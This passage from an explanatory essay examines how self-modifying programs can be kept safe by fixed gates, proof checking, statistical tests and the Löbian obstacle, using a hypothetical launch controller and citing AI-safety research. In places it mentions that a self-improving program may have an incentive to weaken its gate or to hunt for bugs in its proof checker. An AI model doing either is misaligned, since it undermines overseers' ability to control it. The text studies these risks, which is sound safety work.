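This conclusion is reliable because every step of the real program follows an arrow in the diagram. A run that reached 7 would trace a path from Even to Seven, and there is no such path. However, the diagram may contain paths that the program can never follow. If we use only two classes, Seven and Not seven, the step from 5 to 7 requires an arrow from Not seven to Seven. The search then finds a path to a launch, and a gate using these classes would reject the body even though it is safe. Computer scientists call such a diagram an over-approximation because it allows everything the program can do and perhaps more. Searching it will find a path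 for any launch the program can reach, but may also raise a false alarm.

Choosing the classes takes ingenuity, but whoever proposes the body can also propose the classes. The gate only has to check that no arrow is missing, which in this example means checking the earlier proof that the counter stays even.

Steinhardt considered a more ambitious property than avoiding one output. In his example, a program replaces the routine that chooses its actions and tries to prove that, after some finite time, the new routine will always yield higher utility than the old one would have. He conceded that this is probably undecidable for arbitrary routines. His answer was much like Yudkowsky's answer to Waser, except that here the program itself chooses a routine that is easy to reason about. He expected the objection that this would severely limit the program, and replied that these techniques have been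 extraordinarily successful on fairly complex systems.

### Replacing one sorting routine with another

Another participant in the same debate described a robot arm in a box with cake ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that has more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The programmers are unhappy with the cakes, so they let the planner edit the program's own code as long as the module approves each edit. If the planner proposed replacing a bubble sort routine in the code with merge sort, would the module approve?

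Bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping any that are out of order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. For a million numbers, bubble sort may need about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million, so switching from bubble sort to merge sort is an improvement.

One reply in the debate was that a module designed without self-modification in mind would leave the program safe but unable to improve itself effectively. That seems right for a module that can only estimate where the arm will go, because it has no way to assess a new sorting routine, which doesn't move the arm. A gate that checks proofs could easily approve replacing one sorting routine with another. A list of numbers has exactly one arrangement in increasing order, and both routines return it. The edited program therefore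 gives the same outputs as the old one, so the proof can show that any property that depends only on outputs carries over, without mentioning the button or the puppy.

Replacing one sorting routine with another can still change how the program behaves. If the program sorts records by date, two records may share a date, and their order could affect a later step. The usual versions of bubble sort and merge sort keep such records in their original order, but some other fast routines do not. Merge sort also needs extra memory, so it might run out where bubble sort would have finished. Running out of memory can't cause a launch in our controller, but it could break a guarantee that the controller answers every request.

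A planner that bakes better cakes has to make different plans, so it can't be proved to behave identically to the old one. For that kind of change, the safety module must either keep vetting every plan or check a proof that covers every plan the new planner could make. The launch controller's read-only gate takes the first approach, so it needs no proof about the sorting routine or the planner. In the original story, the planner could propose edits to the safety module. Making the module read-only prevents this, but predicting whether an arm will hit a button is still much harder than recognising a signal on a wire.

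### Proofs about code that changes while it runs

Standard program verification attaches a condition to each point in the code and proves that the instructions there preserve it, which assumes that the instructions stay the same. In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) searched for work on invariants of self-modifying programs and found only MIRI's research and one rarely cited paper from 1995.

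His search missed at least one important result. In *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped the assumption that code is fixed and treated instructions as ordinary data in memory. Suppose a program writes the instruction "send report" over the instruction "wait" at address 200, and then jumps to address 200. In their method, the proof must show that address 200 contains "send report" before the jump, just as it must show any other fact about memory that the jump depends on.

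They proved the method sound in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq, and used it to verify small programs, including a loader that starts an operating system, code that generates other code as it runs, and code that copies itself. The guarantees assume that the method's mathematical descriptions of the MIPS and x86 processors are accurate. The results show that self-modification doesn't prevent a proof when the programmer knows in advance which modifications the program can make. A controller that accepts source code from outside doesn't meet that condition, so it would still need a gate.

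In 2007, a person had to construct each of these proofs, so a gate that required one for every update would have been impractically slow. AI has changed this. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had the AI model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs.

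Each test in OSS-Fuzz has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Claude had to prove that this program would exit normally on every input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the results cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test them all. The proofs assume that mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system match the real ones. The proofs are about the compiled code, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them.

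The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One was a security hole in libexpat, a library for reading structured text. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

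Memory errors matter for the launch controller because they are a common way for data to overwrite code. If the gate reserves 100 bytes for a message but copies 200 bytes into that space, the extra bytes may overwrite the gate's instructions or the address of its next instruction. The body could then take over the gate by sending a long message, even without permission to write to the gate's memory. A proof like Claude's would rule this out, provided that the gate also refuses messages larger than the proof covers.

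A proof of the no-crash property does not show that a library does its job. A temperature library that always returned 20 degrees would have this property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification and the model. Engineers using a proof-checking gate could soon produce a proof for every update, but they would still have to decide what each proof should establish.

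### Keeping the same invariants from release to release

The libraries and the kernel change only when people edit them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies a fixed gate to Antahkarana, an open-source system for running AI agents that can revise its own rules. An AI model proposes each action, and a component called the control ring allows or blocks it. If the ring allows the action, it issues a token valid only for that action. The components that act on the outside world require a matching token, so they correspond to the launch wire.

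The system can also propose changes to itself, but only in a format that covers thresholds and blocked categories of action. The format cannot express changes to the code that evaluates proposals, so the system cannot propose editing that code, much as if it were stored in read-only memory. A change that makes the rules stricter can take effect automatically once it passes the tests, but one that loosens them needs a person's approval. In one demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59. A later release also let the system improve its own abilities, but it similarly could not edit the criteria for accepting a change. In one experiment, it raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

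Soni built a simplified model of the system with 291 reachable states and used a program to check all of them. The check confirmed that, in the model, no action bypasses the ring, each token works only once, and an agent takes no action after a supervisor stops it. Soni then broke the model in three ways to test whether the checker could detect a violation. The checker found the shortest route to an unauthorised action, which took four steps.

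Over six more releases, the system gained memory, parallel tool use and groups of cooperating agents, and its test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. Soni reran the checks at each release, and the original invariants held every time without changes.

Getting the same result at every release is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an exhaustive check of the 291-state model had to give the same result each time if the model stayed the same. The growing system, however, could have stopped matching the model. Soni tests for this by replaying records of the system's actions through the model and looking for any action the model forbids. Such tests can reveal a mismatch but cannot prove that none exists. Soni acknowledges that the model leaves out the learned component that scores risk, that the tests are his own, and that he has observed but not proved that the invariants are preserved across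 releases.

The read-only gate doesn't need this re-checking, because its proof holds for every possible body. Soni's system is more useful than a controller that refuses one signal, but its gate has to evaluate each action, partly using a learned score.

### What the fixed part costs

Nobody can improve the fixed part while the guarantee is in force. If the engineers had frozen seL4's C code before verifying it, they would have frozen at least 144 defects into it. To repair a gate, people have to disconnect the wire, replace the gate and prove the theorem again for the new one, and the old theorem doesn't cover what happens in between. If the gate checks proofs, its formal system can't change either. If mathematicians, or the controller itself, find a good new axiom that makes some proofs much shorter, the gate will reject every proof that uses it.

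The specification stays fixed too. Bukatin objects that the invariants people care about most can't be fixed in advance, because people and AI systems will have to discover and refine them together. This objection is strong for an invariant meant to protect everyone's interests, but weak for one like "never send this signal", which the engineers can state completely at the start.

A gate that requires a proof for every change also rejects safe changes that lack one. It should reject fewer as AI systems get better at writing proofs, and a program that proposes its own changes can favour ones that are easy to verify, as Steinhardt suggested. Other participants in the 2013 debate doubted that this would be enough for successors much smarter than their makers. A read-only output gate avoids these rejections by accepting every body, but it blocks only the one forbidden signal and guarantees nothing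 else about what the body does.

Either gate can block only actions that pass through it. The proof shows that the launch controller will never send the launch signal along its wire, but it doesn't rule out an operator taking a harmful action because of something in the controller's reports.

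## Why ask for a proof of every change instead of good evidence?

Requiring a proof of every change means rejecting many safe successors, more than if good test results were enough. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines on such evidence. Yudkowsky asks for proof because a self-modifying program may change itself an enormous number of times, and a risk small enough to take once can be ruinous if repeated at every change.

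### A billion small risks

Suppose the launch controller replaces itself a billion times, and each replacement independently has a chance *p* of producing a program that launches. The chance that no replacement produces one is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000,000, which is very close to e^(−1,000,000,000 × *p*).

| Chance of a launch at each change | Chance of no launch in a billion changes |
|---|---|
| One in a million | e^−1000, or about 1 in 10^434 |
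| One in a billion | e^−1, or about 37% |
| One in 100 billion | About 99% |

Testing can't realistically show that a process belongs in the last row. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 100 billion, engineers would have to watch about 300 billion changes without a failure, which is 300 times as many as the controller will ever make.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes Yudkowsky's requirement that no change should add a significant independent risk to the total probability of catastrophe. Proofs meet this requirement because, if the axioms are true, the billionth theorem is as reliable as the first.

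He doesn't claim that proof removes all risk, and dismisses the idea that it is about "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling". The axioms may be false, and the theorem may be about the wrong thing. He also limits the proposal to certain changes at certain stages of development, such as early edits to the code that interprets the program's goals. Those edits happen inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for a proof to describe them.

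### Failures that happen together

The arithmetic assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that every replacement relies on the same testing laboratory, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being unreliable and otherwise never makes a mistake. Each change still carries at most a one-in-a-million risk, but the chance of surviving all billion changes is at least 999,999 in a million, because all the risk comes from whether that one laboratory is reliable.

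Steinhardt used this point against Yudkowsky in the online discussion of the tiling paper. He agreed that risks must not accumulate, but thought tools other than logic could prevent this. He suggested a supermartingale, a randomly changing quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value.

Suppose the quantity is a danger score between 0 and 1, where 1 means a launch has happened, and the score stays at 1 after a launch. If the score is a supermartingale, its average over all possible futures never rises above its starting value. Each future with a launch counts as 1 in that average, so the chance of a launch, over any number of changes, is at most the starting score.

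For example, suppose the score starts at 1/128, and each change is equally likely to double it or set it permanently to 0. The expected next score equals the present one. A launch requires seven doublings in a row, which has a probability of 1/128. Individual changes can be very dangerous, since a controller whose score reaches 1/2 has an even chance of launching at the next change. The danger of the whole series stays small because the score usually falls to 0 before reaching 1/2.

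Another participant objected that this mostly restates the goal. If each change had a fixed independent risk, a launch would be certain in the long run, so the score would have to start at 1. Requiring a supermartingale with a low starting score therefore rules out a fixed independent risk, but gives no method for building a program without one. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful anyway, because it suggests a rule that a program could follow, which is to take a risk only when it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much.

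A second objection was that if the numbers came from statistical tests, the tests would have to resemble the situations the program meets later, and every change of context could break the guarantee. One reply was that some statistical tests don't need independent samples from one unchanging source. That is true, but every test needs some assumption that connects the sample to what comes next.

### Risks that shrink

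The risk can also differ from one change to the next. Suppose the engineers allow a 0.5% chance of a mistake at the first change, 0.25% at the second, 0.125% at the third, and so on, halving each time. The total is

> 0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 1%

The chance of any mistake is at most 1%, however long the series runs. This holds even if the mistakes aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

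The later tests have to be stricter, but the number of comparisons they need can grow slowly. Suppose engineers compare the old and new controllers on many cases, score each comparison between −1 and 1, and find an average gain of 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, they can accept the change with an error risk of δ after about 200 × ln(1/δ) comparisons. The first change needs about 1,060 comparisons, and the thirtieth needs about 5,080, even though its allowed error risk is 500 million times smaller.

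If each change gets half the previous allowance, the billionth change would need about 140 billion comparisons. It would need only about 9,200 if the allowances shrank more slowly, with change number *k* getting 1%/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These allowances also add up to 1%, because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) and almost all the terms cancel in the sum.

So a very long series of changes doesn't by itself make statistical evidence useless. Its usefulness depends more on what is being measured. These figures are for an average gain of a fixed size, which shows up in a few thousand cases, whereas a rare launch may not show up in that many.

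### Statistical Gödel Machines

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a design based on the shrinking allowance. Its Statistical Gödel Machine requires a statistical test for each change instead of the proof required by the original Gödel machine. All the tests share one risk budget, typically 5% over the program's lifetime.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Any method at all proposes a change.
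2. A cheap screening test discards proposals that look useless.
3. A promising proposal goes to a confirmation test on fresh data. The *k*-th confirmation may use 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of risk, so the first gets 2.5% and the second about 0.83%.
4. If the proposal passes, it replaces the current version. If not, the current version stays, and the allowance is spent either way.

One of the confirmation tests works like a bet. The tester starts with one dollar, multiplies it by 1.2 when the new version does better on a case, and multiplies it by 0.8 when it does worse. If the new version is no better than the old one, the expected amount never rises, so the money is a supermartingale. By the same reasoning as for the danger score, the chance that it ever reaches 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The first confirmation therefore requires 40 dollars, and the tenth requires 2,200. This use of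 Steinhardt's tool limits errors in the evidence but doesn't directly measure the danger of a launch.

In one experiment, a program adjusted how finely it divided an interval when approximating 36 integrals, and the researchers repeated the whole series of changes 2,000 times. With screening alone, the program adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. It adopted none with the full procedure, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%. The average final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, with about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

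A simpler policy, which confirmed each change at a fixed 5% level and ignored the total, also made no errors in these runs and used slightly fewer resources, so the shared budget alone doesn't explain this result. With a stricter definition of success for the integrals, even screening alone made no observed mistakes.

A 40-round simulation compared the two confirmation policies. Between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs included at least one unjustified change under the fixed level, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shared budget. Nearly all the difference came from changes that had no effect. The shared budget also blocked useful changes. When the best available improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 under the fixed level.

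The researchers also ran the procedure on a real learning system, an image classifier called ResNet-18. The first proposal, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 confirmation draws, and the gate accepted it. The second looked 0.43 points better on the development images. In confirmation, only the new version was right 401 times and only the old version was right 405 times, so the gate kept the old one. This shows that the procedure works, but two decisions are little evidence of how it would perform over a long series. The first version of the paper also reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on another image benchmark, CIFAR-100. The revised version gives the gain in matched comparisons as 1.5 points and treats those trials as exploratory.

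The guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, every change the program ever adopts improves the quantity the tests measure. It holds only if the confirmation data are fresh and the evaluator stays the same. Wu and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses. Suppose a new controller answers temperature requests better than the old one but launches on one request in a billion. A test of 25,000 random requests has a 99.9975% chance of missing the launch, and the better temperature reports would get the controller accepted.

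The program can undermine the assumptions as well. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this gate for AI agents that produce their own training data and tests. Most statistical guarantees assume that those come from outside. Sengupta writes that breaking this assumption "voids its certificate but does not negate its conclusion", so the program may still be improving, but without a guarantee. Sengupta leaves it as an open conjecture whether the guarantees survive, and omitted this gate from the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

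### Two conditions that some gates cannot meet together

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate that relies on imperfect evidence can go on accepting improvements for ever. At step *n*, let δ*ₙ* be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe proposal, and *aₙ* the chance that it accepts a safe one. The two conditions are:

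> δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition keeps the total risk bounded. The second prevents the gate from doing so by rejecting nearly every change, since a finite total would mean that the system eventually stops improving.

The conflict arises when safe and unsafe proposals look alike. Suppose the gate scores each proposal, and the scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow bell curves of the same width, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. To accept only one in a million unsafe proposals, the gate needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. This threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, so only about 87 in a million safe proposals pass.

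If the false acceptance rates of such a gate may add up to at most 1, the expected number of proposals it accepts in a million steps is at most 87. A gate that never accepts an unsafe proposal and accepts half of the safe ones would accept 500,000. Running the first gate for longer helps little, since its limit rises only from about 33 after 10,000 steps to 87 after a million.

For the infinite case, the theorem first shows that *aₙ* is at most *C* × δ*ₙ*^β, where *C* and β are constants that depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. If the false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p*, for some power *p* greater than 1, a suitable β makes the bounds on *aₙ* add up to a finite number too. The gate then meets the first condition but fails the second.

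This result needs several assumptions:

- Wherever the gate sees safe proposals, it could also see unsafe ones. If some feature separated the two kinds perfectly, the gate could use it.
- The two kinds of proposal keep the same distributions throughout, or at least never become much easier to tell apart.
- Proposals vary continuously, as a neural network's weights do. Scrivens leaves discrete changes, which would include edits to source code, to future work.
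- The risk shrinks as fast as a power law. On a slower schedule such as 1/(*n* (ln *n*)²), the total risk is still finite, and the best possible gate may meet both conditions, though the ceiling for any fixed number of steps remains.

The second assumption is strong for a program that rewrites itself. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that updating an agent changes the agent that generates later modifications. The assumption also rules out a simple remedy, testing later proposals for longer. Averaging 100 independent tests would widen the gap between the two bell curves from one standard deviation to ten, and the same strict threshold would then let through almost every safe proposal. The 9,200 comparisons for the billionth change don't contradict the theorem, because the assumption excludes this kind of longer testing.

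Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for their own kind of gate. If no test can produce evidence above a fixed strength, the expected number of changes the gate accepts is finite. For tests of up to 512 better-or-worse comparisons, the bound on that number is 2^512 times the risk budget, which is too large to matter in practice. They add that stronger evidence in later tests can avoid the limit.

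Scrivens recommends gates that accept a change only after verifying that it is safe. In one example, a small neural network steers a robot between obstacles. Suppose the robot never comes closer than 0.326 units to an obstacle, and changing the network's weights by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most 44.57 × *d*. Any change smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, then leaves the robot clear of every obstacle. The gate accepts every network within that distance of the original and rejects all others.

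The theorem doesn't apply to this check, even though the check is also a yes-or-no rule applied to a list of numbers, because the overlap assumption fails. The ball contains only safe networks, so a gate that uses the ball's location can accept some safe networks while rejecting every unsafe one. The theorem covers only gates whose information mixes safe and unsafe networks everywhere. A gate can avoid that limit if it is built on a reason why some region is safe, which a proof provides.

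In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) compared the two approaches on a network with 240 weights. None of the eighteen gates that had learned from labelled examples met both conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained during the experiment, rejected every change after step 42. These failures support the theorem less than they appear to, because any gate with a constant error rate automatically fails the first condition.

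The ball check accepted all 500 small changes without an error. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation. But the bound used to set the ball's size, 44.57, was estimated from sampled changes with a safety factor. The provable bound for a network of this size was about 141, which gives a much smaller ball. For a network with 17,408 weights, the provable radius was 0.00003. To make changes outside the ball, the system has to verify a new starting point and draw a new ball around it.

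Scrivens did this 42 times while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and detected no safety violations in 200 steps. The bounds at that scale were again estimates. If an estimate is too low, a ball may contain unsafe models. Each new ball needs a new estimate, so the risk can again accumulate, which the method was meant to prevent.

### When past performance stops being evidence

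Test results may also predict a successor's future behavior less reliably than the same results would predict its predecessor's. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) attributes this to capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a family of programs can fit.

Suppose a program labels points on a line "yes" or "no" according to whether a polynomial is positive there. With a polynomial of degree 9, it can reproduce any pattern of labels on any ten different points. Fitting ten points perfectly is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything, because it could have fitted random labels equally well. Getting a hundred points right with the same degree would be better evidence. But if the program is allowed to raise the degree for every new batch of examples, it can keep fitting any labels, however many examples it gets.

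The general theorem assumes that all examples are independent draws from one fixed source. A finite sample can then guarantee future performance for every possible source if and only if the set of all programs that self-modification could reach has limited capacity. Limiting the capacity of each program separately isn't enough, because a large set of simple programs can have a high capacity.

This concerns worst-case guarantees. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, large neural networks often perform well on new data even though their capacity is too high for such guarantees. A program that keeps increasing its capacity may also do well, but its record can't prove that it will do so on every source of data.

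The proposed remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if the new version passes two checks. It must beat the old version by a set margin on separate validation data, and it must belong to a family of limited capacity that the engineers chose before seeing those data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a minimum amount.

The probability of a mistake doesn't grow with the number of changes, even if the program reuses the same validation data each time. If the validation sample is representative for the whole family at once, every decision is sound. This works like the single testing laboratory because the engineers have made all the failures depend on one event, an unrepresentative sample.

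However, the rule can't allow a billion changes. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best program in the family has an error rate of 10%, and every accepted change must gain at least one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. The guarantee also concerns the average error rate, so it can miss rare launches, as the Statistical Gödel Machine's can. It holds only while the gate stays fixed or changes in ways that preserve the limit. Wang and colleagues point out that a program rewarded for improvement may have an incentive to weaken the gate.

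### Do proofs accumulate errors too?

A proof-checking gate also relies on axioms, a checking program and a specification that could be wrong, and every proof it accepts depends on the same three. If the axioms are inconsistent, the gate could accept a safety proof for any program, including one that launches immediately.

A bug in the proof checker is a correlated failure of the kind Steinhardt had in mind. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the checker has a bug, and that each proof submitted to a buggy checker has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it and letting through a program that launches. The risk from the first change is one in 100 million. The total risk grows with each change, and after a billion changes the bug, if there is one, has almost certainly caused a launch. But the total never exceeds 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the checker has no bug.

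So the risk of error can grow as proofs accumulate, but it can't exceed the probability that one of the shared parts is faulty. Engineers can reduce that probability before the program starts by keeping the checker small and having several independently written checkers examine each proof. They shouldn't count on a flaw staying hidden, because a capable proposer that searches for one could find it much sooner than a rate of one in a million proofs would suggest.

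Each change still carries some independent risk because the checker runs on physical hardware. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and turn a rejection into an acceptance. If this happened once in a trillion checks, a billion changes would carry a total risk of about 0.1%. Running each check on two machines and requiring both to accept the proof would reduce the total risk to about one in 10^15, provided the machines fail independently.

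If every proof uses the same specification, such as "never send this signal", an error in it is a single risk, and people can check for it once. But if every new version comes with a new specification or a new model of its processor, each of these may contain a new mistake. New axioms add risk in the same way. If each generation adds an axiom because it seems plausible, and each axiom has an independent one-in-a-million chance of making the system prove something false, the chance that a billion generations add no such axiom is again e^−1000.

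## Why can a program not simply prove that its successor is safe?

A program that accepts only successors it can prove safe will reject an exact copy of itself, even if both are safe. The program's designers can prove it safe by assuming that its formal system is reliable, an assumption the system itself cannot prove. AI safety researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, who published the theorem behind it in 1955.

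### A controller that asks for a proof

The read-only installer avoided this difficulty because it stayed in place while the rest of the program changed. Suppose instead that the code for checking proofs belongs to the launch controller, and goes when the controller goes. This controller, C, follows these instructions:

The program refuses every request to launch. When it receives the source code of a program Y with a proof attached, it checks whether the proof is a valid proof in the formal system T that Y is safe. If so, it hands over to Y. Otherwise it keeps running.

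T contains Peano arithmetic, and "safe" again covers every chain of successors.

An engineer who trusts T can prove C safe in a few lines. Suppose some chain of acceptances starts with C and ends in a launch. C itself never launches, so the chain must have a second program, Y, which C accepted. C accepts a program only with a proof in T that it is safe, and T proves only true statements, so Y is safe. This means no chain starting with Y ends in a launch, which contradicts the assumption.

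The engineer needs T only to be consistent, not sound, meaning that T never proves both a statement and its opposite. If a chain starting with Y ended in a launch, a finite record of the chain would show this, and T can check any finite calculation. T would then prove both that Y is safe and that Y is unsafe. So if T is consistent, C is safe.

### The same argument inside T

Now somebody offers C a replacement called D, which answers temperature requests faster but checks proofs in T exactly as C does. D is safe for the same reason as C. But C needs a proof in T, and the natural attempt goes like this:

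1. D never launches.
2. If D accepts a program Y, then T proves that Y is safe.
3. If T proves that Y is safe, then Y is safe.
4. Therefore D accepts only safe programs, so D is safe.

T can prove lines 1 and 2 by analysing D's source code. The engineer accepted line 3 because they trusted T, but here line 3 has to be a theorem of T for every program Y.

Let Y be Bad, a program that launches on its first request. T proves that Bad is unsafe, because running Bad demonstrates this. If T also proved line 3 for Bad, it could conclude from the two that "T does not prove that Bad is safe". An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a system that fails to prove even one statement must be consistent. T would therefore have proved its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

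MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) describes the same gap. Fallenstein, then researching mathematical models of behaviour at Bristol University, explains that the program has to start from "the new version acts only when it has proved that the outcome is good" and infer "the new version acts only when the outcome is good". People make this step without hesitation, since they would have chosen a different formal system if they didn't trust this one.

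A cleverer proof that skips line 3 won't help. If T were inconsistent, it would contain a proof that Bad is safe. Somebody could attach that proof to Bad, D would accept it, and Bad would launch. So if D is safe, T is consistent. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so any proof in T that D is safe would yield a proof in T that T is consistent. If T is consistent, no such proof exists.

C therefore rejects D. It also rejects an exact copy of C, a copy with a typo corrected, and a copy with merge sort in place of bubble sort. T can prove that *if* C is safe, then so is the merge sort copy. But C's instructions require a proof that the copy is safe, and T can't prove that C is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes that such an agent can't affirm the soundness of even the reasoning it used before any modification.

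C can still accept some replacements. T can prove the safety of a program that rejects every replacement or one that accepts only exact copies of itself. But C can't accept another program that judges replacements the way C does.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem shows that T can't prove line 3 for every program. We might still hope that T could prove it for the harmless ones, but Löb's theorem rules that out too:

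> If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a proof system T can prove "if T proves that Y is safe, then Y is safe" for a particular program Y only if T can already prove that Y is safe, which makes the conditional unnecessary. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this in terms of trust. One proof system trusts another about a statement if it proves that the statement is true whenever the other system proves it. A system can therefore trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

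The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself:

> L: "If T proves L, then P."

Arithmetic can express such a sentence for much the same reason that a program can print its own source code. The proof also needs two facts about T, both of which T can verify about itself. If T proves a statement, it also proves that T proves that statement, because it can check the finite proof. And if T proves both "if Q, then R" and Q, it proves R.

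We begin by asking what would follow if T proved L.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L says.
2. T also proves "T proves L", by checking the proof of L.
3. Putting these together, T proves P.

So if T proves L, then T proves P. We used only facts that T can verify, so T can also prove "if T proves L, then T proves P". T also proves "if T proves P, then P", by the assumption of Löb's theorem.

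4. T combines the two statements and proves "if T proves L, then P".
5. That statement is L, so T has proved L.
6. T can check this proof, so it proves "T proves L".
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

The argument works whether or not P is true. If P is "Bad is safe" and T proves line 3 for Bad, then T proves that Bad is safe, and C gives Bad the launch wire.

This is why engineers can't fix the controller by adding an axiom that says "everything this system proves is true", where "this system" includes the new axiom. Löb's theorem would apply to the enlarged system, which would therefore prove every program safe. *a simple model of the loebstacle* notes that the strongest patches lead to inconsistency in this way, while some weaker ones let a program put a task off forever because it always relies on a successor to do it.

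Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which P is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

The engineers are in the same position as the controller, one level up. They proved C safe by assuming that T is consistent, which isn't a theorem of T. If they wrote every principle they accept into a formal system, Löb's theorem would apply to that system too.

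### The self-destruct game

Fallenstein turned the obstacle into a game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, an online post from 2012. The player faces Professor Quirrell, a fictional wizard, and starts with a score of one. In each round, Quirrell shows the player the source code of a program, and the player has three options:

- Take the winnings, which ends the game and keeps the score.
- Double down, which doubles the score. In the next round, the program that Quirrell has just shown chooses the move.
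- Self-destruct, which ends the game and loses everything.

Quirrell will make the player self-destruct if he can. Self-destructing stands for a launch, and doubling down stands for accepting a successor. The player should double down on a program only if neither that program nor any program later in the chain of doubling down will ever self-destruct. Fallenstein designed the game to isolate the problem of telling safe rewrites from unsafe ones, leaving aside whether a rewrite is an improvement.

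A player who always takes the winnings is safe but scores only one. To score higher, a program has to recognise other programs as safe. Fallenstein considered a family of programs that do this using stronger and stronger formal systems.

The weakest system, PA(0), is Peano arithmetic. PA(1) adds the axiom "if PA(0) proves F, then F" for every formula F. PA(2) adds the corresponding axioms about PA(1), and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the axioms added at each step are about the system below, not the system being built.

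The program AI(*n*) searches an enormous but fixed number of the theorems of PA(*n*). If it finds one stating that the program on offer is safe, it doubles down. Otherwise it takes the winnings.

Suppose AI(7) is playing and Quirrell shows it AI(6). PA(7) can prove AI(6) safe as follows. AI(6) never self-destructs, and it doubles down only on programs that PA(6) proves safe. Whatever PA(6) proves is true by the extra axioms of PA(7), so those programs are safe. AI(7) finds this short proof and doubles down.

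If Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of itself, the same argument needs "whatever PA(7) proves is true", which is an axiom of PA(8) but not of PA(7). Because the search has a fixed limit, what AI(7) does could in principle be proved in PA(7) by going through every theorem within the limit. But that proof would be long, and we wouldn't expect it to fall within the limit itself, so AI(7) takes the winnings.

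Suppose Quirrell is generous and shows AI(6), then AI(5), and so on down to AI(0). The score doubles seven times and reaches 128. AI(0), as Fallenstein puts it, "has run out of math to believe in", so the game ends when Quirrell shows it a copy of itself.

A program that recognises its own source code and doubles down only on exact copies would do much better against a Quirrell who kept showing it copies. But like the self-copying controller, it could never accept an improvement.

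### What the controller loses at each handover

Each successor in this chain uses a weaker system than its predecessor, so it rejects some safe programs that its predecessor would have accepted. One example is a controller that searches for a contradiction in PA(6), launches if it finds one, and rejects all replacements. It is safe because PA(6) is consistent. PA(7) can prove that the controller is safe, since one of its extra axioms says that if PA(6) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. PA(6) can't, because it would have to prove its own consistency.

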